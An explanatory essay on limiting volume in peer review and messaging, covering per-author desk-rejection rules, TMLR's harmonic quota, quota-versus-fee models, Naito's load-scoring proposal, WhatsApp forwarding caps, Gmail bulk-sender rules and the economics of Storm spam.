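Cao and colleagues show that a conference that counts every author can't always avoid this harm by choosing its rejections more carefully. In their ideal outcome, each author over the limit keeps exactly the permitted number of papers, and everyone else keeps all of theirs. They prove that this is always possible with one or two authors, but not with three or more.

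The proof is a small example with three authors, A, B and C, who may each submit one paper. Each pair has written a paper together, so there are three papers and each author is on two. If the conference rejects the paper by A and B, they each have one left, but C still has two. Also rejecting either of C's papers would leave A or B with none. No set of rejections leaves every author with exactly one paper, because that requires three authorships in total, and papers with two authors each always give an even number.

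All three authors in that example have exceeded the limit, so it doesn't show that innocent people have to suffer, but a simpler case does. Suppose a professor has written one paper with each of 26 students, none of whom has submitted anything else, and the limit is again 25. The organisers have to reject one of the papers, and whichever they choose, a student loses their only paper.

Cao and colleagues can't guarantee the ideal, so they propose to get as close to it as possible. For each author, they calculate the share of that person's papers that the conference rejects. They then choose the rejections that minimize the average share while keeping everyone within the limit. In the example of the professor and the student, rejecting the student's only paper removes 1/26 of the professor's papers and all of the student's, for an average of about 52%. Rejecting one of the professor's other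 papers instead removes none of the student's, and the average is about 2%.

Choosing the best set of papers can be a hard search because each paper must be either accepted or rejected. The proposed shortcut lets the computer accept fractions of a paper, which turns the search into a linear program that standard software solves quickly even with ten thousand papers. Cao and colleagues state as a theorem that allowing fractions doesn't change the answer.

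But their own example with A, B and C contradicts this. If the computer accepts half of each paper, every author keeps one paper's worth and loses 50%. With whole papers, the conference can keep only one of the three, so two authors lose 50% and the third loses everything, for an average of 67%. The linear program would therefore choose the half-papers, which no conference can use. Organisers would need a slower method that only accepts or rejects whole papers, which is probably still practical because most authors are well below the limit.

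The remedy also treats a paper as worse to reject if one of its authors is a student with no other submissions, so prolific authors could protect their papers by adding such students as coauthors. The conferences don't publish their records of desk rejections, so outsiders can't check how often students lose papers to these limits, and Cao and colleagues had to test their method on invented cases.

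### The harmonic quota

Shah, an editor-in-chief of the online journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), starts from a different complaint about fixed quotas. A paper by five people takes roughly as much reviewing as a paper by one, but a fixed quota counts it as a full submission for each of the five. Counting it as a fifth of a submission for each would let an author allowed two solo papers submit ten by adding four names to each.

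Shah's harmonic quota falls between these two rules. The organisers choose *N*₁, the number of papers someone may submit if they always write alone, and *N*∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed however many co-authors they have. Each person starts with a budget of *N*₁. A paper with *a* authors then costs each of them

*f*(*a*) = *N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞) / *H*(*a*)

where *H*(*a*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*. The journal accepts a submission only if every author has enough budget left.

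In Shah's example, *N*₁ is 2 and *N*∞ is 20, so a paper with *a* authors counts as 0.1 + 0.9/*H*(*a*) toward each author's limit of 2. For five authors, *H*(5) is about 2.28, and the paper counts as about 0.49. Someone who always writes in groups of five can therefore submit four papers.

| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Most papers, harmonic quota | Most papers, equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
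| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 5 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 7 | 200 |

The formula comes from a model of how readers divide the credit for a joint paper. In this model, which surveys in several fields support, the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/*H*(*a*), the second author half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. A researcher who writes alone but adds four names to every paper in order to submit more would get 1/2.28, or 44%, of the credit for each. If each paper's count against the limit were divided equally among its five listed authors, the researcher could submit ten such papers and collect 4.4 papers' worth of credit instead of two.

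To remove the incentive to pad author lists, the amount a paper counts against each author's quota must not fall faster than the credit does, so it has to be at least 1/*H*(*a*). Shah sets it at exactly that level, which is as generous to teams as possible within that constraint, and then adds a fixed amount for every author, regardless of team size, because each author benefits from the paper and adds to the queue.

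The rule also discourages authors from trading coauthorships. Two people with one solo paper each use 2 units of quota between them. If they add each other as coauthors, each uses 0.70 units per paper, and the total rises to 4 × 0.70 = 2.8.

All this assumes that authors want credit. Some want a long list of publications, perhaps because a hiring committee will count them, and padding the author list still works for them. Listing five authors on each paper raises their limit from two papers to four. But everyone they add must have quota to spare, and a five-author paper uses about 2.5 units in total, compared with 1 for a solo paper.

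The harmonic quota does little to help the student in the earlier example. In Shah's example, a professor who writes each paper with one student can submit two papers, the same number as when writing alone. A third student who wants to submit with that professor still cannot.

Shah also offers a general version for organisers who want to be more lenient towards teams. For example, they can let people who write alone submit two papers and members of 20-person teams submit ten. Each 1/*j* in the sum then becomes 1/*j*^*p*, with *p* chosen to give the limit of ten. In this example *p* is about 0.76, and a paper with five authors counts as 0.37 of a paper towards each author's limit, which allows five papers instead of four. But the protection against padding holds only when *p* is 1, and equal division is the extreme case where *p* is 0.

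TMLR's annual quotas use this general version. The journal announced them on 17 June 2026, and they took effect two weeks later. According to Lawford, TMLR's submissions had tripled in a year, and many people had sent it four to six papers within a week or two.

### Where quotas were not enough

TMLR has not relied on the quota alone. In September Shah chose ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. Ten papers already headed for rejection are not a fair sample of submissions, but the discussions suggest a problem that a quota can't solve, since people can stay within any limit and still submit papers they have barely read.

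Five months after the quota took effect, TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) set out further changes for January 2027. Some authors will have to take an automated interview before the journal sends their paper to reviewers. Every author will have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research plans, although the editors won't enforce this strictly. The editors will also expect more of each paper. They will treat research that anyone could do by giving an AI agent a few generic prompts as a class project, which the journal doesn't publish. This means editors will again have to judge quality, and the automated interviews are meant to reduce the time that takes.

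California Management Review turned from caps to submission fees on 1 September 2026, after its caps failed to contain a sharp increase in manuscripts, Lawford reports. Lawford compares quotas with fees in a mathematical model and identifies two reasons why total submissions can keep rising under a quota. A limit on each author doesn't limit the number of authors, and authors can send their surplus papers to journals without a cap. The political science editors openly hope for a similar shift, with large research groups keeping only the most suitable manuscripts for their journal and sending the rest elsewhere. That relieves the journal's reviewers but may burden reviewers elsewhere, who in a small field are often the same people.

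Another approach is to cap the total number of papers reviewed. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for computational linguistics conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which applies from October, sets the cap at the number of papers its reviewers can handle. Each submission must come with a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair. Papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining capacity.

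Unlike a per-author limit, this keeps the workload within bounds even if the number of authors doubles. It mainly disadvantages newcomers. In May, 38% of the submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and many of them will presumably have nobody qualified to offer as a reviewer. The organisers plan a mentoring scheme to train them as reviewers, but until it is running, a beginner without an experienced co-author will depend on the lottery.

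## Quotas, fees and waiting lists compared in theory

California Management Review's switch from caps to fees raises a question the economist Martin Weitzman examined in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which is when a regulator should fix the amount of something and when it should set a price and let people choose the amount. For a regulator with perfect knowledge, the choice makes no difference. An editor who knew how authors would respond to every fee could get 500 submissions a year by capping them at 500 or by charging the fee that brings in 500.

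The choice matters when the regulator has to guess. A price that is too low brings in too many items, and one that is too high brings in too few. A fixed quantity gets the number right but may turn away items whose authors would have paid a great deal. For a journal, the cost of restraint falls on authors, who give up a chance of publication, and the benefit goes to reviewers, who have less to read. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

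Δ = *σ*² (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit of restraint, and *C*″ is the rate at which that cost rises. The benefit of one more unit falls, so its rate of change, *B*″, is negative. If that benefit falls faster than the cost rises, Δ is negative and the fixed quantity is better.

Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes would bring in the cheapest ones, but it could bring in too few, which would be disastrous, or too many, which would be useless. It is therefore better to order the number needed. A journal near its capacity is in a similar position. If it has reviewers for 500 papers, it can handle 490 or 510 without much trouble, but 700 would force it to rush many of the reviews.

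That favours fixing the total, as ACL Rolling Review does, over a quota for each author. But Weitzman also found that prices work better relative to quotas as the number of independent producers grows. A journal's editors don't know the circumstances of its thousands of authors, but a single price would still lead those who lose least by holding back to hold back most.

Regulators can also combine fees and quotas. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity beats either tool alone. Weitzman also considers letting polluters save unused permits for later or borrow from future ones, much as a token bucket lets users save credits. In the paper's two-period model, this flexibility is never the best choice, because whenever it beats a fixed quantity, a fixed price beats both.

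### Letting authors choose their best work

Lawford models an author who has *M* manuscripts and may submit only *K* of them. An author who can rank the manuscripts submits the best *K*, whether optimistic or pessimistic about their chances.

If the values of the manuscripts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of those submitted is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

Suppose an author has ten manuscripts, with values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a quota allows only the best two to be submitted. The ten values divide the range into eleven gaps that average 1/11 each, so the best manuscript is worth 10/11 on average and the second best 9/11. The mean value of the two submissions is therefore 0.864. Without a limit, the author would submit all ten, and the mean would be 0.50.

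Lawford then considers a fee that produces the same amount of reviewing, an average of two submissions per author. If all authors respond to it alike, they submit every manuscript worth more than 0.8, and the mean value of submissions rises to 0.90. The fee does better because the number of submissions can vary between authors, whereas under the quota everyone sends two. About 11% of authors have nothing above 0.8 and submit nothing, while 32% submit three or more manuscripts.

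| Manuscripts per author | Mean value, no limit | Mean value, quota of 2 | Mean value, fee that brings in 2 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.864 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.929 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.971 | 0.98 |

The means rise down the table because authors have more manuscripts to choose from. This assumes that the manuscripts AI adds are as good on average as the others, which Lawford is careful not to claim. If they are all worse than the author's two best, the quota keeps the average where it was. Without a quota, reviewers would receive every weak manuscript, and the average would fall.

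The comparison also leaves out the value of papers that nobody submits. In the example with ten manuscripts, the quota captures about 35% of their total value for 20% of the reviewing. That suits a journal short of reviewers, but the other 65% is lost if those papers never appear anywhere.

### When a fee hurts some authors more than others

The fee loses its advantage if authors feel it differently. A laboratory may pay from a grant without noticing, while a student pays out of pocket. Lawford gives each author a fee sensitivity, *μ*, which multiplies the fee to give its effective cost. Each author submits only manuscripts worth more than that cost. If authors' manuscripts are equally good on average, and nobody is so sensitive as to submit nothing, the quota gives at least as high a mean value when

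CV(*μ*)² ≥ *K* / ((*M* − *K*)(*M* + 1))

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For ten manuscripts and two slots, the right-hand side is 1/44, so the quota does better once CV exceeds about 0.151.

Suppose half the authors are 15.1% less sensitive to the fee than average and the other half are 15.1% more sensitive. The less sensitive authors submit every paper valued above 0.68, an average of 3.2 each, while the more sensitive submit only those above 0.92, an average of 0.8 each. Reviewers then read some authors' third-best papers while other authors hold back their best. The mean value of submitted papers is 0.864, the same as under the quota.

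The spread in research budgets and incomes is surely much larger than 15%, so under these assumptions a quota would usually beat a flat fee.

But the assumption that all authors are equally good matters a great deal. A quota gives the same two slots to someone whose worst paper is excellent and to someone whose best is poor, while a fee lets the stronger author send more. In Lawford's general formula, the quota wins only if

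*σ*c² − *σ*θ² ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) / (*M*²(*M* + 1))

where *σ*c is the standard deviation of the value at which authors start submitting, and *σ*θ is the standard deviation of their average quality. With ten manuscripts and two slots, equally good authors need a *σ*c of at least 0.12 for the quota to win. If authors' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, the figure rises to 0.23. So a fee suits a journal whose authors differ widely in quality but little in means, and a quota suits the opposite case.

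In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...* (1977), Weitzman reached a similar result for goods such as medical care and legal aid. Equal rations are better than prices at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs are similar and incomes are unequal. Prices work better when needs vary widely and incomes are nearly equal, because willingness to pay then reflects need.

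### How abundance can shut authors out

As authors produce more manuscripts, a journal has to raise its fee to keep the amount of reviewing constant. Eventually the fee can exceed what even a perfect paper is worth to some authors.

Suppose half the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the others, and the journal can review two papers per author. If each author has six manuscripts, the more sensitive half submit 1.2 papers each on average. If each has twelve, the fee needed to keep submissions at the journal's capacity is so high that the more sensitive half submit nothing, while the others submit four each. In Lawford's calculation, the mean value of submitted papers is then 0.833, compared with 0.885 under a quota.

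With a hundred manuscripts each, the gap shrinks to 0.980 against 0.985, but half the authors are still excluded. An editor who looked only at the average quality of submissions would hardly notice their absence. The exclusion is complete only because a manuscript's value has an upper limit. If a manuscript could be worth any amount, even the most fee-sensitive authors would occasionally submit an exceptional one.

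Lawford suggests that journals could use a modest fee to discourage marginal submissions and a quota to stop anyone from sending dozens. Journals could also let authors sell unused slots, which would restore some of the flexibility of a fee, but slots would again go to those who can pay. Papers on different subjects are not perfect substitutes, and *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas may be more efficient than tradable ones for such goods, although economists often expect the opposite.

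### Growth in submissions and the capacity to review them

Lawford holds the amount of reviewing constant. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks how long an institution can keep up if it doesn't. Proper review requires

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items, *L* the reviewing time each one needs and *C* the time available. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and peer review, where mistakes are costly, no mechanical check can settle correctness, a person is accountable and anyone may submit. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI drafting.

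If the total load grows at a rate *g* a year and capacity stays the same, the load reaches capacity after

ln(*C*/*VL*) / ln(1 + *g*)

years, with *C* and *VL* at today's values. At 30% growth, doubling capacity buys ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load buys only 11.4. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles whatever time is left.

| Capacity today | Years to overload at 30% growth | With capacity doubled | With growth halved to 15% |
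|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the load | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 times the load | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 8 times the load | 7.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Naito concludes that slowing growth does more lasting good than hiring. The table supports this for institutions with plenty of spare capacity. For an institution less than about three years from overload, doubling capacity delays the overload longer than slowing growth does. If the institution is already overloaded, slower growth comes too late to delay it.

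Hiring could keep up with the load only if capacity grew by the same percentage every year, which is hard to do with trained people. AI reviewers might keep up, as Kostakos hopes. Naito objects that whoever is accountable for the result would still have to verify the AI's verdict. That objection is persuasive for a judge who must sign every decision, but less so for a journal, which could tolerate occasional mistakes from an AI that rejects obviously broken papers.

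Naito also treats a limit per submitter as stopping the growth in volume once it binds, which is true only if the number of submitters stops growing too. The limit also does not restrict *L*. An applicant who may file only two patents has a reason to put more into each, and with AI the added pages take almost no extra work.

### Scoring the load and capping it

Flow-by-Flow, Naito's proposed system, tries to estimate the reviewing load without judging content. It counts features such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application, and divides each count by its median in a fixed set of past applications. The score is

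*S* = product of max(1, *x*ᵢ)^*w*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the ratio for each feature and *w*ᵢ its weight. An application with twice the usual number of claims, three times the usual references and a short text scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 if all the weights are 1. The short text doesn't lower the score because the formula raises any ratio below 1 to 1. Otherwise applicants could offset a huge number of claims by trimming the pages. Naito multiplies the features because an examiner compares each claim with each reference, so the work grows with the product of the two.

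Patent offices already charge for some of these features, and applicants adapt. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, the number of claims fell but the breadth of protection did not. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. Scoring several features together should make it harder to adapt in this way, though Naito expects AI to eventually learn to get around any published score. Nobody has yet tested the combined score against actual reviewing times.

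The institution also caps the hours its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over. This protects reviewers even if the score is wrong, since a harder item takes up more of the 100 hours. But the cap doesn't keep the queue short. If demand starts at the cap and grows by 30% a year, then after ten years the institution can admit only about 7% of it without letting the backlog grow.

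Some applicants will have good reasons to submit more than their allowance, or something unusually complex. Naito sets four requirements for any route that lets them do so:

1. It must not judge content, because AI judges make mistakes and human judges are the scarce resource.
2. It must not use more reviewer time as more submissions pass through it.
3. Submitters must pay with the time of a person whose identity the institution has verified, and not with money.
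4. Each submission must carry its own cost, so that no single payment or certificate clears a whole batch.

A fee for every submission meets all of these except the third. Naito rejects fees because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day, so a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many people.

### Paying by waiting

Naito describes a waiting room to prove that the four requirements can be met together. The submitter shows an identity document at an office, waits, shows it again, and receives a code that admits one submission to the queue. For a submission that scores above the threshold, the wait might be two hours multiplied by the ratio of its score to the threshold. A submission with eight times the threshold score would need sixteen hours, which the submitter could split into several sessions.

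The wait would stop mass submissions of little value but barely affect valuable ones. If someone's time costs 30 an hour, a two-hour wait adds 60 to the cost of every submission, so an item worth 20 to its sender is no longer worth sending. Naito calculates that the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a submission worth 10,000 with twice the threshold score.

Naito allows companies to hire people to wait, which weakens the case against fees. For a company, each wait then works like a fee of 60, paid in wages, but the institution gets none of the money to spend on reviewers. A thousand submissions need 2,000 hours of waiting, about one employee's working year. Naito replies that the number of people a company can mobilise still limits its volume, which is true, but the limit is loose for anyone with a large budget.

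When people wait in person, the scheme has one advantage over a flat fee, because an hour costs a poorly paid person less money than a well-paid one. But it is harder on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office. Naito doesn't recommend it and would replace it with any gentler method that meets the four requirements. The paper proposes that journals and private platforms start with limits tied to verified identities and a cap on reviewing hours. Courts would find it much harder to justify a limit per person, because people have a right of access to the courts.

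### Three more years, on certain assumptions

Naito simulated how long the system might delay overload, drawing 100,000 sets of assumptions at random and comparing hiring and training alone with a combination of the submission limit and the score. In the median case, load exceeded capacity after five years with hiring and training alone and after eight with the combination. The median delay was three years.

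| Assumptions | Combination lasts longer | Hiring alone lasts longer | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 91.2% | 1.8% | 3 years |
| Score removes half the load at first, and the effect fades within five years | 19.9% | 31.4% | None |
| Score without a submission limit | 76.0% | 6.5% | 1 year |
| Submission limit without the score | 16.1% | 54.9% | 1 year lost |
| Reviewing time per item doesn't grow | 94.5% | 0% | At least 16 years |

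These percentages describe Naito's assumptions, not the chances that the system would work. In the main ranges, Naito assumes that the score removes 50% to 95% of the load at first and that this effect takes 5 to 50 years to fade. Nobody has data on either number. Naito admits that applicants may learn to defeat the score within a year or two.

The submission limit looks harmful on its own because Naito assumes that running the new system takes money away from hiring. If it takes none, the limit never does worse than hiring alone, and it lasts longer in about 80% of cases in fields where volume grows by 50% to 100% a year.

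Two other assumptions favour the system. The limit is assumed to hold volume at twice its starting level, however many new submitters arrive, and every simulated institution begins with at least half its capacity unused. But the journals and archives that adopted quotas in 2026 did so because their reviewers were already struggling. The bottom row of the table suggests that a plain limit could last a long time if authors don't respond by making each item harder to review. There is no direct evidence on how fast the reviewing time per item is growing.

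### Can authors rank their own work?

Lawford's evidence that authors can rank their own papers comes from the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Su, Collina and colleagues (2026), in *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, asked authors with several submissions to rank them before the reviews came out. They counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the papers. Authors' top-ranked papers received 20 citations on average, twice as many as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, at least one author ranked 17 first, though at least one author ranked five last.

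Authors' rankings were only slightly better than reviewers' scores at identifying highly cited papers. When Su and colleagues used rankings to pick out the quarter of papers most likely to be highly cited, 31.8% of the picks were right, compared with 30.7% using reviewers' final scores. An earlier version of the study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), reported that only authors' rankings gave a statistically significant difference in citations. The published version, which uses a different statistical test, also reports a significant difference for reviewers' final scores among accepted papers.

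Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, surveyed authors at another large machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, in 2021. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time. Random rankings would differ 50% of the time, so co-authors share a rough idea of quality. If a quota counted each paper against all its authors, teams would often disagree about which paper to submit.

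The survey also tested whether authors would submit the paper they think best or the one most likely to be accepted. In 7% of comparisons, authors expected reviewers to prefer the paper they thought weaker, so an author who mainly wants an acceptance would submit that paper. In the other 93%, both aims lead to the same choice, which lends some support to Lawford's model.

Imperfect rankings reduce the benefit of a quota but don't eliminate it. If only half of the difference that authors see between their manuscripts is real, the mean value in the example with ten manuscripts falls from 0.864 to 0.68, which is still well above 0.50. They reduce the benefit of a fee in the same way, because authors also judge for themselves which manuscripts are worth paying for.

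Both studies cover only papers that authors had already chosen to submit, and the authors' answers did not affect the decisions. Under a quota, authors would also have to choose among drafts, and their choices would have consequences. People who have barely read their AI-written papers, like most of those Shah questioned at TMLR, would also be subject to the quota and are unlikely to know which paper is best.

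### Spam, other journals and extra accounts

If a spammer's 500 generated texts are equally worthless, a quota of two reduces their number without improving their quality. The result can be worse when the sender's profit and the reader's benefit conflict. A publisher who may add only two books a week will keep the two that sell best, which may be the closest imitations of somebody else's work. A small charge for each item, in money or time, works better against mass-produced spam because each item earns very little.

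Lawford's figures also describe a single journal. Suppose five journals each allow two submissions, and an author with ten manuscripts sends the best pair to the most prestigious journal, the next pair to the second, and so on. The pairs' average values are then 0.864, 0.682, 0.500, 0.318 and 0.136. Reviewers still read all ten papers, and the least prestigious journal gets the two worst. Similarly, Fourie, whom Lawford cites, concludes that fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if some authors give up sooner instead of trying another journal. Patent applicants have less choice of where to apply, since protection in a country usually requires a patent that is valid there.

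A quota also has to apply to each person, not just each account. In the example with ten manuscripts, an author with a second account can send four, and the mean value falls from 0.864 to 0.773. With five accounts the author can send all ten, and the quota has no effect. Naito therefore treats identity checks as a necessary part of any limit on submissions. A fee for each submission doesn't need identity checks, because ten papers cost the same from one account as from five.

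## Forwarding limits on WhatsApp and quotas for bulk email

Meta's WhatsApp can't read messages to decide which to block, because it encrypts them so that only the sender and recipients can open them. Jee (2020), in *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation*, notes that this encryption is good for security but also makes the app a potent breeding ground for misinformation. WhatsApp has responded partly by limiting how widely people can forward a message.

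WhatsApp introduced its first forwarding limits in July 2018, after rumours on the app led to a spate of lynchings in India, according to Udayavani's *Whatsapp sees 70 percent drop in viral forwards after imposing limit* (2020). At one stage, it let people forward a message to 20 chats at a time, and it later reduced the number to five. A chat can be one person or a group. On 7 April 2020, after a jump in forwarding at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the company cut the limit to one chat for "highly forwarded" messages, those already forwarded more than five times.

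Less than three weeks later, WhatsApp announced that the number of highly forwarded messages sent worldwide had fallen by 70%. The Next Web, in *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020), and other outlets all took this figure from the company's statement. WhatsApp did not explain in the statement how it had measured the drop.

The new rule would have produced a large fall almost by definition. Someone who used to send a message to five chats at once and now sends it to one has cut their forwards by 80%, and going from an average of 3.3 chats to one would be a 70% cut. People could still forward the same message again to another chat, so the figure suggests that a little extra effort put many of them off. It is a much weaker guide to misinformation, because the count includes jokes and sound medical advice and leaves out rumours that people copied into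 a new message. Some of the fall might also have come without the limit, as the first rush of pandemic messages passed.

### Delaying a message or stopping it

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated the earlier forwarding limits. They joined public WhatsApp groups about politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia and recorded what people posted from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after. Images are usually shared unaltered, so the researchers used digital fingerprints to track about 784,000 distinct images from group to group.

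They then built a network from the groups' membership lists and ran a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Each person is in one of three states:

1. A susceptible person has not seen the message.
2. An exposed person has received it in a group but not passed it on.
3. An infected person has forwarded it, which exposes everyone in the groups that receive it.

The simulation starts with one infected person chosen at random. At each step, exposed people become infected with a probability that depends on how viral the message is. Each infected person can send the message to a limited number of groups. Melo and colleagues tried limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups, the last being WhatsApp's limit for broadcasts.

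The lower limits slowed the message by a factor of about ten, however viral it was, but it still reached the whole network. The paper's conclusion gives the greatest delay as a factor of about 100 compared with a limit of 256.

That outcome is partly built into the model. In the basic version nobody ever loses interest, so people who have seen a message keep getting new chances to forward it, and a limit can do little except delay the outcome. Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which messages expire. A message that lasted 100 steps exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 usually infected nearly all of them. They report this version only for a limit of five, so it doesn't show whether a lower limit would make some messages die out before they spread.

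A rough calculation suggests that limits do stop some messages. Suppose each person who forwards a message sends it to *k* groups of *n* people who haven't seen it, and a share *p* of them forward it in turn. Each forwarder then produces

*k* × *n* × *p*

new ones, and the message dies out if that number is below 1. With groups of 100 and a limit of five, a message survives if more than one reader in 500 passes it on. With a limit of one group, it needs more than one in 100. The cut of 2020 would therefore stop messages that fall between those two rates, while an alarming rumour that one reader in ten forwards would keep growing under either limit, only more slowly.

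Delay is useful if the message goes stale or somebody corrects it in time. In the real data, 80% of the images lasted no more than two days. To see how far a message could get in that time, the researchers kept the limit at five and replaced the model's abstract steps with waiting times from the images they had tracked.

| Country | Groups | Users | Groups in the largest connected network | Simulated spread with a limit of five |
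|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 92.6% | 60% of users exposed within 200 minutes |
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 65.2% | About half infected in about two days |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 55.3% | More than two weeks to infect 80% |

Fact-checkers could respond within two weeks, but hardly within 200 minutes. Posts of the same image followed each other much faster in India, and when the researchers looked for the reason, they found more automated, spam-like behaviour there. A limit designed for people who forward messages on impulse is less effective against automated forwarding. Melo and colleagues recommend a temporary quarantine, in which WhatsApp would switch off forwarding for suspect users or for a single suspect item, especially around elections. Unlike the simple limit, a quarantine would require someone to decide which users and items are suspect.

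The data covered only public groups, although most conversations on WhatsApp are private. The simulated limit is also stricter than WhatsApp's because it caps the number of groups a person can ever reach, while WhatsApp's limit applies to each act of forwarding. The researchers didn't test the one-chat limit, which WhatsApp introduced about seven months after their study came out.

### Messages that get no reply

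In October 2025 WhatsApp began testing a monthly cap on messages to people who don't reply. 9to5Mac quotes the example of someone who meets a new contact at a conference and sends three messages, all of which count towards the cap unless the contact answers. According to Storyboard18, a sender who reaches the cap can't message any more unresponsive people until the month ends but can still message everyone else.

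Conversations between friends don't count toward this quota, so WhatsApp can set it low without inconveniencing most users. Whether a message counts depends on whether the recipient replies, and the company never has to read the text. This is a better design than a cap on all messages, which would restrict a talkative family as well as a spammer.

A reply restores the sender's quota, which weakens the cap. A scammer who opens with a friendly question, as if to a wrong number, may get many polite replies, and a language model can then keep the conversation going. An advertiser who sends the same offer to thousands of strangers will get few replies, so the cap should reduce advertising more than fraud. WhatsApp did not disclose the limit it was testing, and the reports cover only the start of the trial, so the cap's effect on spam remains unknown.

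### Gmail's threshold for bulk senders

The sender's email provider can count and limit outgoing messages, and the recipient's provider can count incoming messages and set conditions for accepting them.

Gmail limits an ordinary account to 500 emails a day and a business account to 2,000, according to *Gmail Bulk Sender Guidelines*, a blog post from YAMM, a company that sells mail-merge software. These quotas don't cover mail sent from other companies' servers, which is how most large mailings reach Gmail users.

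Google uses the volume of incoming mail to trigger requirements for senders. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. These rules don't cap volume, so a shop with a million subscribers may still email all of them every day. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, and it now delays or rejects messages that don't comply.

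Authentication here involves three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that the domain approved the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. DMARC checks that the domain that passed these tests matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain owner specify what the recipient's provider should do if it doesn't. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from all senders and all three standards from bulk senders, whose marketing messages must also offer one-click unsubscribing.

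Authentication ties mail to a domain. If recipients complain about a domain, Google can count the complaints against it the next day, and other people can't easily ruin the domain's reputation by forging its address. Authentication doesn't prove that a message is honest or welcome, since spammers can authenticate their domains too.

The unit of counting matters as much for email as it does for papers and books. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together, so a company that sends 2,500 from its main address and 2,500 from a promotional subdomain is a bulk sender. Someone trying to evade the threshold would have to register more domains, each of which costs money and starts without a reputation. The threshold is also slightly imprecise, since Google's definition covers anyone who sends "close to 5,000 messages or more" in 24 hours.

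### What a quota does to a spammer's profit

Spam is a good test of volume limits because it depends on sending enormous numbers of messages. In the spring of 2008, a team of computer scientists measured those numbers by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions to the rest, and changed some of the instructions so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy took no money, and the researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page.

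Over 26 days, Storm's machines addressed 347.6 million of these emails. The emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails. Those sales would have brought in $2,731.88.

Spammers usually work on commission for a programme that handles payment and delivery. The researchers assumed an even split, under which a million emails earned the spammer about $3.93. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studies the spam trade, puts these commissions at 25% to 60%.

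A spammer's profit is then

*q*(*sm* − *c*) − *F*

where *q* is the number of emails, *s* the chance that one of them leads to a sale, *m* the commission on a sale, *c* the cost of sending one email and *F* the fixed costs. Hiring someone else to send the spam cost around $80 per million at the time, about 20 times what it earned. Storm evidently sent pharmacy spam at a profit because its operators used other people's computers, so that *c* was close to zero.

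The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of the network. Scaled up, Storm was sending roughly 890 million pharmacy emails a day and earning $3,500 a day in commission. They put the cost of running it at the wages of two or three good programmers. If that came to $1,000 a day, different measures would have had these effects:

| Measure | Commission a day | Cost of sending | Profit a day |
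|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Half as many emails | $1,750 | $0 | $750 |
| A fifth as many emails | $700 | $0 | −$300 |
| A charge of $5 per million emails | $3,500 | $4,450 | −$1,950 |

Halving the volume removes 70% of the profit because the business still has to pay its programmers, and a cut of more than about 71% makes it lose money. A charge of five dollars per million emails is far more effective for its size. It comes to one two-thousandth of a cent per email, which no ordinary user would notice, but the business would lose money on every extra email it sent.

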